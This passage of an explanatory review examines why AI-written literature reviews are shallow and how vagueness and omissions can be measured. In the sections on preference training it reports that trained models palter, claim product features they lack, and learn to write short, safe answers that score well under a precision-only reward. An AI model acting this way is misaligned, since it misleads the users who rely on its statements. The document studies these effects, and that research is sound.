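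They showed the pairs to two kinds of preference model. Four were reward models, which give each answer a score that developers can use in training. The other three were general-purpose models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) that the researchers prompted to choose the better answer. For each pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the model preferred the vague answer and 0 if it did not. Let hᵢ be the same for the majority of three human judges. For N pairs,

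skew = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N

miscalibration = (|m₁ − h₁| + |m₂ − h₂| + … + |m_N − h_N|) / N.

Skew is the share of pairs in which the model chose the vague answer. Miscalibration is the share in which it disagreed with the human majority. Both measures are necessary, because the model and the human majority could each choose the vague answer half the time and still disagree on every pair.

### What the preference models chose

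The reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time. For both vagueness and jargon, they disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs, which is slightly worse than a coin toss would do on average. This disagreement rate, called miscalibration, averaged 39.4% across all five features. The general-purpose models also differed most from people on vagueness and length.

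Jargon is an example of how such a preference might arise. In the test pairs, people chose the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time, while the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. But in a sample of 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Presumably, answers with technical terms are often better for other reasons, such as the writer's knowledge of the subject, and a reward model can learn to favour the terms themselves.

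Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared pairs of answers, measuring how strongly the difference in each feature correlated with which answer was chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The model therefore moderately favoured features that people slightly disfavoured. These averages include list formatting, which people also liked, so they don't measure the preference for vagueness alone.

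It is less clear why training would favour vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise general statements less because such statements are harder to prove wrong, but the researchers did not test this.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the vagueness result. The questions were too specialised for ordinary raters, so three of the researchers judged these pairs. Their judgements agreed well, but they knew what the study was about. The pairs also compared breadth with depth, and people can reasonably disagree about which they need. For a question about how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions, the specific answer discussed models such as BERT and training on ambiguous dialogues, while the vague one had eight labelled headings, from data to future directions. Someone new to the subject might prefer the vague answer. In a separate test of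 formatting, the reward models also preferred list-like answers 89.5% of the time, so the headings may have helped the vague answer to win.

### Retraining preference models to reject vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the preferences by adding examples to the training data. They took pairs in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the worse answer vague, and labelled the unchanged better answer as preferred. They trained the reward models further on 1,000 such pairs, then did much the same for the other features.

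Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because it fell by 22.7 percentage points for vagueness (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 36.0) and by 17.0 for jargon. The changes for length (down 3.4), list formatting (up 4.7) and agreement with the user (up 3.8) were small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers retrained the models on vagueness, jargon and length together, the share of vague answers the models chose fell from about 61% to 38.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

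A fairly small set of examples can therefore weaken reward models' preference for vagueness. But GPT-4o produced the vague answers for both the retraining and the test, so the models may have learned partly to recognise GPT-4o's style when it is asked to be vague. Bharadwaj and colleagues also did not use the repaired reward models to train a language model, so their study shows that preference models favoured vague answers, but not how much vaguer this makes a language model's writing.

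### What preference training did to two small models

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, did compare models before and after preference training. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth. They looked for four forms of it:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent text with no substance.
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, such as "many experts say".
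- Paltering is the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk.
- Unverified claims are confident statements without evidence.

The study tested Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which are both small and now old. Their preference training aimed at immediate user satisfaction. OpenAI's o3-mini judged the answers. The table gives the reported increase in each form after training.

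| Form | Shopping advice | Advice from 100 kinds of AI assistant | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

Satisfaction also rose, and more than 80% of answers received the top rating after training. The increases were by far the largest for shopping advice, where the scenarios came from the same earlier project as the retrained models. The figures for the other two settings are probably a better guide to how far the effect spreads.

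In another test, Liang and colleagues controlled the information the model had about a product. When it had no information on a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before preference training and 84.5% after. When the information showed that the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question. After preference training, these beliefs were not much less accurate, but the model's statements depended on them less. In this case, preference training encouraged unsupported claims as well as empty writing, so the two pressures can work together.

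The forms also differed in how much they harmed customers' decisions. Paltering did the most harm after training, its estimated effect having grown from −0.49 to −0.89 on the study's scale. Empty rhetoric had no measurable effect before or after training. If this holds for scientific summaries, leaving out the patients in whom a drug failed would mislead a doctor more than a paragraph of generalities would. However, a shopper given an empty answer can still check the price, while someone relying on a review may have no other source.

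The categories fit scientific writing imperfectly. Phrases such as "may" and "in some patients" can be weasel words in an advertisement but accurate in a report on an uncertain finding. Human judges also agreed very little about which answers contained bullshit (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The o3-mini judge matched the human majority in 70% to 90% of cases, but the majority view is not a firm standard when the human judges agree so little.

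### Rewarding accuracy alone can make text shallower

Trying to reduce hallucination by rewarding only factual precision, the share of a text's claims that sources support, can favour answers with fewer correct facts. An answer with a single, correct claim has a precision of 100%, so training would favour it over an answer with 45 correct claims out of 50, which has a precision of 90%.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that a model trained in this way learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. A model could also score well by making general statements, since "The drug affects blood pressure" is less likely to be wrong than a figure in mmHg. The penalty for errors that Kalai and colleagues propose could have the same side effect in a long text if detail earned no credit.

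The researchers therefore rewarded a combination of precision, detail and relevance to the question. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar method that combines precision with recall, the share of the relevant facts that an answer contains. Its checklist of relevant facts comes from what the original model could already state correctly. This could stop training from making answers less detailed, but it would not reward a model for facts that the original model could not state, such as the result of an obscure trial.

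### Evidence on newer models

There is evidence from 2026 that models still guess. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 86%, according to the technology site Live in the Future. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the 86% must be a share of the questions it did not get right, which would mean it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. The site gives rates of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Models with similar knowledge can therefore differ widely in how often they guess, and developers seem to have considerable control over this.

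The evidence on style is more mixed, as some studies have found preferences for specific answers over vague ones. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists a bias towards specific details, including numbers and complex terms, and another towards answers with citations, whether or not they are correct. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a bias towards specific information even when general information would be more useful, but also one towards simple explanations over more accurate ones. These preferences could reward a review full of unchecked figures and references. They are compatible with Bharadwaj and colleagues' result if preference models respond to signs of expertise, since a long list of topics and a precise number can both look like expertise.

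Researchers have tested newer models for a preference for length more often than for vagueness, and the results vary by model. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a score above zero meant a model preferred padded answers. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. All five models tested usually recognised when a longer answer was more complete. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for length in 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but measured it in only one way.

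Reward models can also prefer concise answers to wordy ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested them on pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems. One model based on Llama picked the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was concise but only 56.2% when it was wordy. DeBERTa, an older model, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise. Developers seem to have corrected the old preference for length, in some cases too far. They may also have corrected the preference for vague answers, but none of these tests repeated the comparison of vague and specific answers.

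People may not be the main source of the problem. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* found that people rewarded substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1 in more than 116,000 comparisons of 51 models. Yet a model trained on the combined ratings would still learn to flatter. This result concerns flattery, but it resembles the finding on jargon, where a weak tendency in human choices became a strong one in the models trained on those choices.

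### How much this explains shallow reviews

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested single answers to single questions, and most of Liang and colleagues' scenarios concerned products or advice. Neither study tested literature reviews. Their results best explain the empty sentence, such as the one about cardiovascular health, and the paragraph that lists eight aspects of a topic with no definite claim about any of them.

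Training incentives explain other weaknesses less well, such as the gaps left by missing full texts. One expert found little insight in the syntheses of research on the Spanish plume, but a preference for vagueness cannot explain this, because the syntheses were full of specific, sourced facts. They also exaggerated agreement, which fits better with the results on assertive writing.

GPT-4o did much better with OpenScholar than on its own, and preference training cannot explain that difference either. A preference for general statements may make shallow writing the default, but OpenScholar's better process overcame much of that shallowness without retraining GPT-4o.

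## Measuring vagueness and information density in a text

When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preference models, they knew which answers were vague because they had told GPT-4o to make them vague. Ordinary reviews are not labeled this way, so researchers have looked for measures that need only the text. A program can apply such a measure to thousands of papers at little cost, but identifying what a text should have contained takes an expert or a list of the field's important findings.

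### Sorting sentences into general and specific

Louis and Nenkova (2011), in *Automatic identification of general and specific sentences by leveraging discourse annotations*, built a classifier to distinguish general from specific sentences in news articles. They called a sentence general if it made a broad statement about a topic and specific if it gave details.

No sentences labelled as general or specific existed to train a classifier, so Louis and Nenkova derived labels from a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles in which linguists had marked how neighbouring sentences relate. In 1,403 pairs, the second sentence gives an instance of what the first describes. For example, one sentence reports that investors are still pouring cash into money funds, and the next reports that the assets of 400 funds grew by $1.5 billion in a week. Louis and Nenkova labelled the first sentence in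 each pair general and the second specific. These labels were indirect but reasonable, since when people judged the sentences of 32 such pairs, the majority agreed with the label for 55 of the 64.

The program describes each sentence by features such as its length and its counts of numerals, proper names, plural nouns, adjectives and words of opinion. It also measures how rare the words are. If n of the N documents in a large collection contain a word w, the word's inverse document frequency is

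idf(w) = log(N / n),

which is high for a rare word such as "systolic" and low for a common one such as "health". The classifier weights these features and produces a probability that the sentence is specific. With all its features it got 75.9% of the training collection's sentences right in cross-validation, where guessing would get 50%.

The words the classifier had learned from the *Wall Street Journal* made it less accurate on Associated Press sentences. Five readers judged each of nearly 600 new sentences, about half of them from the Associated Press. On the Associated Press sentences, the classifier matched the majority judgment 81.1% of the time without using particular words, but only 59.2% of the time when it also used the words learned from the *Journal*. Words such as "prices" and "officials" had marked general sentences in financial news but were a poor guide elsewhere.

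In *Fast and Accurate Prediction of Sentence Specificity*, Li and Nenkova (2015) made the method faster and more accurate. Their program, Speciteller, needs no grammatical analysis and combines two classifiers. One uses features that are easy to count or look up, such as capital letters, numerals and how readily a word evokes an image. The other uses groups of words that appear in similar contexts. Both were first trained on 2,796 labelled sentences. They then took turns labelling new sentences and adding those labelled with the highest confidence to the shared training data. After 34,000 additions, the combined program classified 81.6% of 885 test sentences correctly, compared with 77.4% for the earlier method.

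Speciteller's output runs from 0 for the most general sentence to 1 for the most detailed. The University of Pennsylvania gives two examples about cheating in school tests. A sentence reporting evidence of "widespread cheating" in "several states" scores 0.048. One about altered answers at 40 schools in California scores 0.898. The score of a whole text T is the average over its sentences, weighted by length:

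specificity(T) = Σ |s| × P(specific | s) / Σ |s|,

where |s| is the number of words in sentence s. The two examples have 15 and 22 words, so a text consisting of both would score (15 × 0.048 + 22 × 0.898) / 37, or about 0.55.

A higher specificity score does not mean better writing. Li and Nenkova cite earlier work in which exceptionally well-written science journalism was more general overall than other science journalism. In their own test, sentences from the children's edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* averaged 0.45 and the matching originals 0.70, and the lower score is appropriate for younger readers. They also cite a finding that news summaries by the software of the time were more specific than the articles, while human summaries were less specific than the articles. This is probably because those programs mostly copied whole sentences, but the finding shows that machine writing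 is not always vaguer than human writing.

The scores are harder to trust on scientific text. *Predicting Specificity in Classroom Discussion* (2019) points out that Speciteller depends heavily on its training data, which came from newspapers. Nearly every sentence in a technical review contains rare words and abbreviations, so a sentence that only lists method names could score as detailed. The program also scores each sentence alone. "The drug had no effect in these patients" is vague by itself but clear if the previous sentence described people with kidney disease. In *Improving the Annotation of Sentence Specificity*, Li, O'Daniel and colleagues therefore had people judge sentences in context and mark where the surrounding text supplied the missing detail.

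Measures of vagueness and information density do not show whether a text is true. If a summary of the invented blood-pressure trial gave the reduction as 9 mmHg instead of 6, its specificity score would stay the same.

### Surprisal and how it varies

Another approach uses the probabilities that a language model gives to each token. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. A token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one that the model was almost certain of has a surprisal close to 0. For a text of T tokens x₁ to x_T, the mean surprisal is

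m = (1/T) × Σ −log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The coefficient of variation, c = σ / m, measures how unevenly surprisal is spread across tokens, where σ is the standard deviation of the tokens' surprisals and m is their mean. Surprisals of 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits have a mean of 2 and a c of 0.35. Surprisals of 0, 0, 0 and 8 bits have the same mean but a c of 1.73. Psycholinguists' uniform information density hypothesis is that people tend to spread information evenly, as in the first case, so that listeners can keep up.

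A closely related quantity is entropy, the surprisal one should expect at a given position before seeing the next token. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, define the entropy at position t as

hₜ = −Σ p(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) × log p(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum covers every token v the model could choose. Surprisal depends on the word that actually came next, whereas entropy depends only on how uncertain the model was about it.

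A reader learns little from a predictable word, so higher surprisal is usually taken to mean more information. In their study of "slop", Shaib and colleagues interpret it the opposite way. They scored texts with GPT-2, a 2019 model, and took higher mean surprisal as a sign of lower information density. They cite the uniform information density hypothesis, but that hypothesis concerns how evenly information is spread. It could justify treating high variation in surprisal as a warning sign, but it does not imply that a higher mean indicates less information.

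Some evidence supports the reversed interpretation. Louis and Nenkova found that general sentences had a higher perplexity (the exponential of mean surprisal) than specific ones. They had noticed that general sentences in the news often contain catchy phrases, such as "pour cash" into funds, and that language models assign these phrases low probability. But in the encyclopedia articles that Li and Nenkova studied, more specific sentences tended to have higher perplexity, with rank correlations of 0.37 for Wikipedia and 0.53 for the *Britannica*. The relationship seems to depend on the kind of text.

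Surprisal measures how unusual the wording is, and wording can be unusual because of a vivid phrase, a technical term or a typing error. If GPT-2 assigns high surprisal to "mmHg", the term would count against a precise medical summary under the reversed interpretation. The usual interpretation also has a problem, because a string of random words would seem extremely informative.

The choice of information measure can change which text looks denser. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, compared 200 samples of older machine writing and human writing. GPT-2 predicted the machine text more easily (average perplexity 30.2, against 40.0 for the human text), so by that measure the machine text carried less information. But ordinary file compression shrank the machine text to 58.7% of its original size and the human text to 54.1%, which suggests that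 the machine text was less repetitive and carried more information.

### Counting ideas in the three summaries

Propositional idea density, Shaib and colleagues' other measure of information, needs no language model. It treats verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions as signs that a sentence is asserting something, and divides their number by the number of words:

idea density ≈ (verbs + adjectives + adverbs + prepositions + conjunctions) / words.

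The full method also adjusts the count for certain sequences of these words. One can do the unadjusted count by hand for the three summaries of the blood-pressure trial.

| Summary | Words that count as ideas | Ideas | Words | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | in, 12-week, of, aged, to, lowered, systolic, by, against, but, had, in, with | 13 | 31 | 0.42 |
| Widened ("The drug lowers blood pressure in older adults") | lowers, in, older | 3 | 8 | 0.38 |
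| Empty ("The drug shows promise for cardiovascular health") | shows, for, cardiovascular | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |

The empty summary has the highest density. The measure counts grammatical connections, so it gives "for" as much weight as "lowered". It doesn't count nouns, so "placebo", "mmHg" and "kidney disease" lower the faithful summary's score by adding words, although they are much of what makes it useful.

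The vague summary's lead is tiny, and it would be reversed if the four numbers (412, 60, 75 and 6) also counted as ideas, because the faithful summary would then score 17/31, or 0.55. But two words of padding, "clearly" and "great", are enough to beat that score. "The drug clearly shows great promise for cardiovascular health" has five ideas in nine words, a density of 0.56. Using this measure as a target for training or editing would therefore reward adjectives and adverbs.

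Dividing by length also hides how much a text contains. The faithful summary has 13 ideas by this count and the empty one has 3, but the ratio doesn't show this difference. For two summaries of about the same length, the raw count would be more informative, though it wouldn't show whether the 13 ideas were the right ones.

### What copy-editors mark as slop

Shaib and colleagues wanted to know which qualities make readers dislike a text, and whether software could detect them. They asked 19 people working in fields such as language technology, writing, linguistics and philosophy to define slop. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven factual errors, seven repetition and five low density. The researchers grouped the answers into codes and merged vagueness with information density because the two seemed redundant. After discussion with professional copy-editors, they had seven codes.

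Three of the copy-editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, then applied the codes to 150 news articles and 100 short answers to search queries. The articles included some written by humans, some written by AI, and some written by AI but meant to sound human. For each text, an editor first decided whether it was slop overall, then highlighted the faulty passages and assigned codes to them. All three editors worked on the same 45 articles and 10 answers so that the researchers could measure agreement between them.

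The table gives two measures of that agreement. On both, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Gwet's AC₁ is more reliable than kappa when a label is rare.

| Code | What the editors looked for | AC₁ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Many words with little information, or statements that fit almost any context | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Relevance | Material that does not serve the question or topic | 0.24 | 0.17 |
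| Factuality | False, invented or misleading statements | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Bias | One-sided claims, or no point of view where the text needs one | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Coherence | Poor organisation that makes the text hard to follow | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Tone | Unnatural, wordy or unsuitable language | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Shaib and colleagues call density one of the dependable codes because its AC₁ is above 0.5, but agreement varied widely between pairs of editors. Two editors agreed almost perfectly (0.94), but mostly that density was not a problem, since the code's prevalence for that pair was only 7.3%. Each agreed much less with the third editor (0.23 and 0.30), who evidently used the code far more often. For news articles alone, agreement among all three editors was 0.45. So trained editors can agree on what low density means and still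 differ widely in how much of it they will tolerate.

The editors agreed even less on whether a text was slop overall. The pairs' kappa values were −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, and their AC₁ values ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. Yet the pairs often highlighted the same passages, with overlaps of 64% to 80%. The editors seem to have noticed similar faults but disagreed about how many make a text slop.

All seven codes helped predict the overall label. Relevance was the strongest predictor, followed by density and tone. Texts in which an editor had highlighted more passages were more likely to have the slop label (a correlation of 0.63). In news articles, the significant codes included density, relevance, coherence, tone and bias, while in the search answers, which averaged 55 words, factual errors and structure mattered most. Because the same people supplied the codes and the overall label, these results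 show what influenced their judgements, not whether other readers would share them.

Shaib and colleagues trained simple classifiers on several sets of measures to predict the label, and the classifiers did poorly. The researchers reported the AUROC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen slop text higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 0.5. The best results were 0.64 and 0.68, depending on the type of classifier, and came from grammatical features alone, such as how deeply clauses are nested. The set that contained surprisal did worse overall, although it did best on news articles. The researchers did not report how surprisal did by itself, so their reversed interpretation of it remains untested. People also barely agree on the label, which limits how well any classifier can predict it.

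Language models did no better at identifying slop. Given the editors' full guide, GPT-5 agreed with the human labels at about the level of chance (kappa 0.01). It called 8% of the texts slop, while people had called 34% slop. People had also given that label to only 38% of the texts GPT-5 picked, and random picks would have matched 34% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini had similar kappas. When GPT-5 had to highlight the faulty passages, 14% of the text it marked overlapped with the editors' highlights, and it found 11% of what they had marked. Giving it five worked examples did not help (13% and 10%). Qwen-7B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task, reached 32% and 30%.

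GPT-5's judgement also depended on how the researchers asked the question. When they asked about one code at a time, it found low-density passages in every news article in the comparison, while the editors found them in 32%. A model that calls only 8% of texts slop but finds low-density passages in all of them is poorly suited to comparing reviews. These were 2025 models, and later ones may do better.

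None of the texts in this study were scientific reviews. Some of the news articles came from popular-science magazines such as *Scientific American* and *Discover*, but these are written for general readers. Copy-editors are also trained to notice wordiness rather than a missing distinction between two mechanisms. The codes may also categorise shallow writing in a way that doesn't suit science. When Shaib and colleagues added examples from another project to train Qwen, they put that project's category "lack of specificity and detail" under relevance, not density. A review that never gives an effect size could therefore be coded as irrelevant, as low in density, or as neither if its sentences are short and well organised.

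### Why authorship detectors do not measure depth

Like the word counts in biomedical papers, even a perfect detector of machine-written text would show only whether a machine wrote a text, not how good it is. Using one to find shallow text requires assuming that such text usually comes from a chatbot. Recent tests also show that some detectors are least reliable on the kind of prose found in scientific papers.

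Creanga and Dinu tested a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa. At its default threshold, it flagged 76.3% of human-written arXiv abstracts as machine-generated. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed the false positives, but the classifier then detected only 1.2% of machine-generated texts. Creanga and Dinu also report an AUROC of 1.000, which is hard to reconcile with these figures because a perfect AUROC means that some threshold should separate the two groups.

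The classifier's scores seemed to depend on how varied the vocabulary was. It detected every text that a model had written in the style of someone with a PhD, but completely missed a child's explanation of the food chain, which repeats one sentence pattern ("the bunny eats the grass", "the fox eats the bunny"). A measure of shallowness should not give its best score to the plainest and most repetitive text.

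Creanga and Dinu also tried a method that compares the sequence of events in a text, treating each verb as an event. On arXiv text its AUROC was 0.385, which is below chance, so more often than not it ranked the human abstract as the machine-made one. Scientists tend to use nouns like "analysis" where a storyteller would use verbs like "analysed", which leaves few events to compare.

Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own detector, which looks for sharp rises and falls in entropy. Its AUROC averaged 0.871 across seven collections but was only 0.563 on answers to biomedical research questions. They think that human-written text full of specialist terms fluctuates much as machine text does, and they warn of more false alarms on technical writing. They inferred this from the scores and did not count the false alarms.

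Newer general-purpose models are much better at detecting generated text. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,000 human texts and 15,000 generated ones. The eight models from 2026 averaged 93.7% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.6% of the human texts, while two models from 2023 and early 2024 averaged 52.0% accuracy. Detection can therefore be more accurate than the false alarms on arXiv abstracts suggest.

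When explaining their decisions, the models often cited generic wording as evidence of a machine and specific detail as evidence of a person. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave "specific examples" as a reason for attributing a GPT-3.5 text to a human. Such explanations may not reflect how a model decided. But if they do, a detailed AI-written review is more likely to pass as human, and a scientist who writes in generalities is more likely to be accused of using AI.

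Lists of telltale words also go out of date. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) examines 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Words associated with AI spiked around 2024 and then faded. The papers also became harder to read, with longer words, but this change began before language models were available. A heavy academic style is therefore weak evidence of chatbot use, and readability formulas cannot show whether the longer words carry more information.

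### The signs that Wikipedia editors look for

Wikipedia's volunteers have reviewed a great deal of suspected AI writing and compiled a guide to the signs they notice. Some entries concern formatting, such as too much bold type, but two describe shallow content more directly.

One sign of vagueness is superficial analysis, in which a comment on a fact's significance replaces an explanation. The comment is often an "-ing" phrase after a comma, as in "The drug lowered systolic blood pressure by 6 mmHg, underscoring its importance in cardiovascular care." The phrase doesn't explain why a fall of 6 mmHg matters or for whom. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* lists superficial analysis among the most telling signs of AI writing, and editors can search for commas followed by "-ing" phrases and for the word "underscoring".

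Vague attribution is another problem, as in "Experts regard the drug as a promising option." A reader cannot tell who the experts are, how many there are, or what they based their opinion on. This is a serious fault in a literature review even if the statement is true, because a review should show who found what.

Both habits are common in human writing. Hicks (2025), in *LLM writing is shallow and superficial*, reposted part of Wikipedia's list for undergraduates to help them deepen their own analysis. Text from before 2023 is almost certainly human-written, yet editors who search for the signs find them in such text "startlingly often", according to Wikipedia's AI Cleanup guide.

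The guide estimates that an expert user of language models who tags ten pages as AI-generated has probably accused one editor falsely, while people who seldom use the models do only slightly better than chance. These figures measure how well people identify AI-written pages, but how often a passage with an "-ing" comment is shallow would be more useful for assessing a review. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors* reports that the guide recommends looking for several signs together and not relying on automatic detectors alone.

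The editors also warn against simply removing the signs, which Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing describes as possible symptoms of deeper problems. Those problems can remain after someone has polished the text and are then harder to find. Deleting "underscoring its importance in cardiovascular care" would improve the sentence about the drug, but the reader would still not learn that the drug had no effect in people with kidney disease.

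## Checking a review against what experts know

A reader needs the sources to check whether a review's statements are true, and a list of what the review should contain to find omissions. Several recent tests of AI-written reports use both, and readers can do smaller versions of these checks by hand.

### Splitting a text into claims

A long text is rarely all right or all wrong. Checkers therefore break it into atomic claims, short statements that each assert one fact, and look for support for each. The approach became widely known through FActScore, a method that Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. They split machine-written biographies into claims and measured the share that Wikipedia supported. If S of a text's N claims have support, then

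factual precision = S / N.

The faithful summary of the invented blood-pressure trial contains six claims: the trial lasted 12 weeks, it had 412 participants, they were aged 60 to 75, the drug was compared with placebo, it lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg, and it had no effect in people with kidney disease. If the summary gave 9 mmHg instead of 6, someone judging whole sentences would have to reject all of it. A checker who went claim by claim would find five of the six supported (83%) and could identify the one that wasn't.

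Writers do not repeat a citation after every sentence, so a program that checks only sentences with citations will miss much of a report. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, a test of reports by deep research agents, had a model work out which earlier sentences each sentence depends on. Let C(s) be the sources cited in sentence s, and let r₁, r₂ and so on be the earlier sentences it relies on. The sources to check are then

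V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(r₁) ∪ C(r₂) ∪ …

In their example, a sentence with a citation reports that layered solar cells exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories. The next sentence attributes this to the layering of different materials and has no citation, so the program looks for evidence in the first sentence's source. A later sentence claims that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, which a careful reader would want to check first. Nothing earlier in the text supports this claim, so the program classes it as having no source and never compares it with evidence.

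The number of claims also depends on who splits the text. In Han and colleagues' sample, human annotators found 7.22 claims per paragraph, while GPT-5-mini, with the settings they adopted, found 5.19. The model's claims still covered 91% of the content of the human ones, so it had mostly split the text into larger claims. A larger claim is marked wrong if any detail in it is wrong, so precision scores from checkers that split text differently are hard to compare.

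Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, used a language-model judge to check claims in 100 reports from each of four commercial systems against their cited sources. The judge gave each claim 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for no support. They published the average score and the share of claims with full support, from which one can calculate the other two shares to within about a percentage point.

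| System | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini | 55% | 36% | 9% |

OpenAI's system had the most citations with full support and also the most with none. Gemini's had the fewest of both, so it ranks last on full support but first on avoiding unsupported citations. A partly supported claim may often be broader than its source, as when a report cites a trial in people aged 60 to 75 for a statement about all older adults. The table covers 2025 systems, so it is more useful for showing how rankings depend on the measure than for choosing a product.

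### Safe claims and missing points

A review can get perfect factual precision by saying very little. "High blood pressure is common in older adults", "Treatment can reduce cardiovascular risk" and "Patients respond differently to medication" are all easy to support. Adding such sentences to any text that contains an error raises its precision, because it adds supported claims without risking new mistakes.

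The remedy is to measure what the text covers as well. Experts list M points that a good review must contain, and a checker counts the number K that appear:

key-point recall = K / M.

Precision P and recall R are often combined in the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose experts name eight essential points about the blood-pressure drug, including the size of its effect, its lack of effect in people with kidney disease, and a rival trial that found no benefit. A shallow review covers only one of these points, although all ten of its claims are supported. A specific review covers six, with two of its twelve claims unsupported.

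| | Shallow review | Specific review |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 10 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Key points covered | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Factual precision | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Key-point recall | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.22 | 0.79 |

If reviews are judged on precision alone, the shallow review wins. An ordinary average of precision and recall would still give it 0.56, but F1, their harmonic mean, stays close to the lower of the two. Since precision cannot exceed 1, F1 cannot exceed 2R / (1 + R), where R is recall. For a review that covers one point in eight, that limit is 0.22, however much safe padding it adds.

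Padding can still raise a better review's score. If the writer of the specific review added twelve trivial but true sentences, precision would rise to 22/24, or 0.92, and F1 from 0.79 to 0.83, although readers would have twice as much to read and learn nothing new. F1 also treats all errors alike. If one of the two unsupported claims were a wrong dose, a doctor would be safer with the shallow review. It is therefore better to report precision and recall separately and to read the unsupported claims. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports factual accuracy and information recall as separate measures.

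### Where the key points come from

A recall score is only as reliable as the list it is measured against. One way to get a reliable list is to choose the evidence before writing the question. Xie and colleagues collected documents from volunteers, found web pages with the evidence needed to interpret them, and then wrote a question that required both. They put the useful pages in a closed collection with others that were irrelevant, outdated, one-sided or inaccurate. Because they wrote the question from known evidence, they know what a complete report should contain.

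One test's designers had to discard 180 of their 280 candidate tasks because some had several plausible interpretations or no single path to a solution, and others were too easy. A literature review task would often fail the same filter, because two specialists can reasonably organise a field in different ways. For open questions like these, test designers usually ask experts what a good report should include.

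*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) took this approach in a test called FINDER. It has 100 research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. Seven experts expanded these from an earlier test by adding details such as length, scope and format. Experts also wrote a checklist for each task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash removed vague or irrelevant items, leaving 419 in total, or three to five per task. Checklists this short can show whether a report did what the user asked, but probably not whether it drew every distinction that matters to a specialist.

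DEER has a longer rubric, a set of written criteria for scoring. Han and colleagues started from 80 existing standards for reports and research in 20 fields, and a panel of experts condensed them into seven broad dimensions and then into 101 items. Some items assess whether a required component is present wherever it is needed, and others assess how well the report handles it. A language-model judge scores each item from 1 to 10 and gives a short reason. The same items apply to all 50 tasks, so the scores can show whether a system is generally weak at, for example, stating its assumptions.

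A general rubric cannot contain the facts of a particular field, so DEER adds guidance for each task. The tasks come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. A specialist turned each question into a request for a report, removed anything that gave away the answer, and listed what an adequate report should cover. A second specialist looked for gaps and ambiguities in the list. Each entry is a statement that someone can check against the report. For the blood-pressure drug, "states that the drug had no effect in people with kidney disease" leaves much less room for argument than "discusses differences between patients", which a single vague sentence could satisfy.

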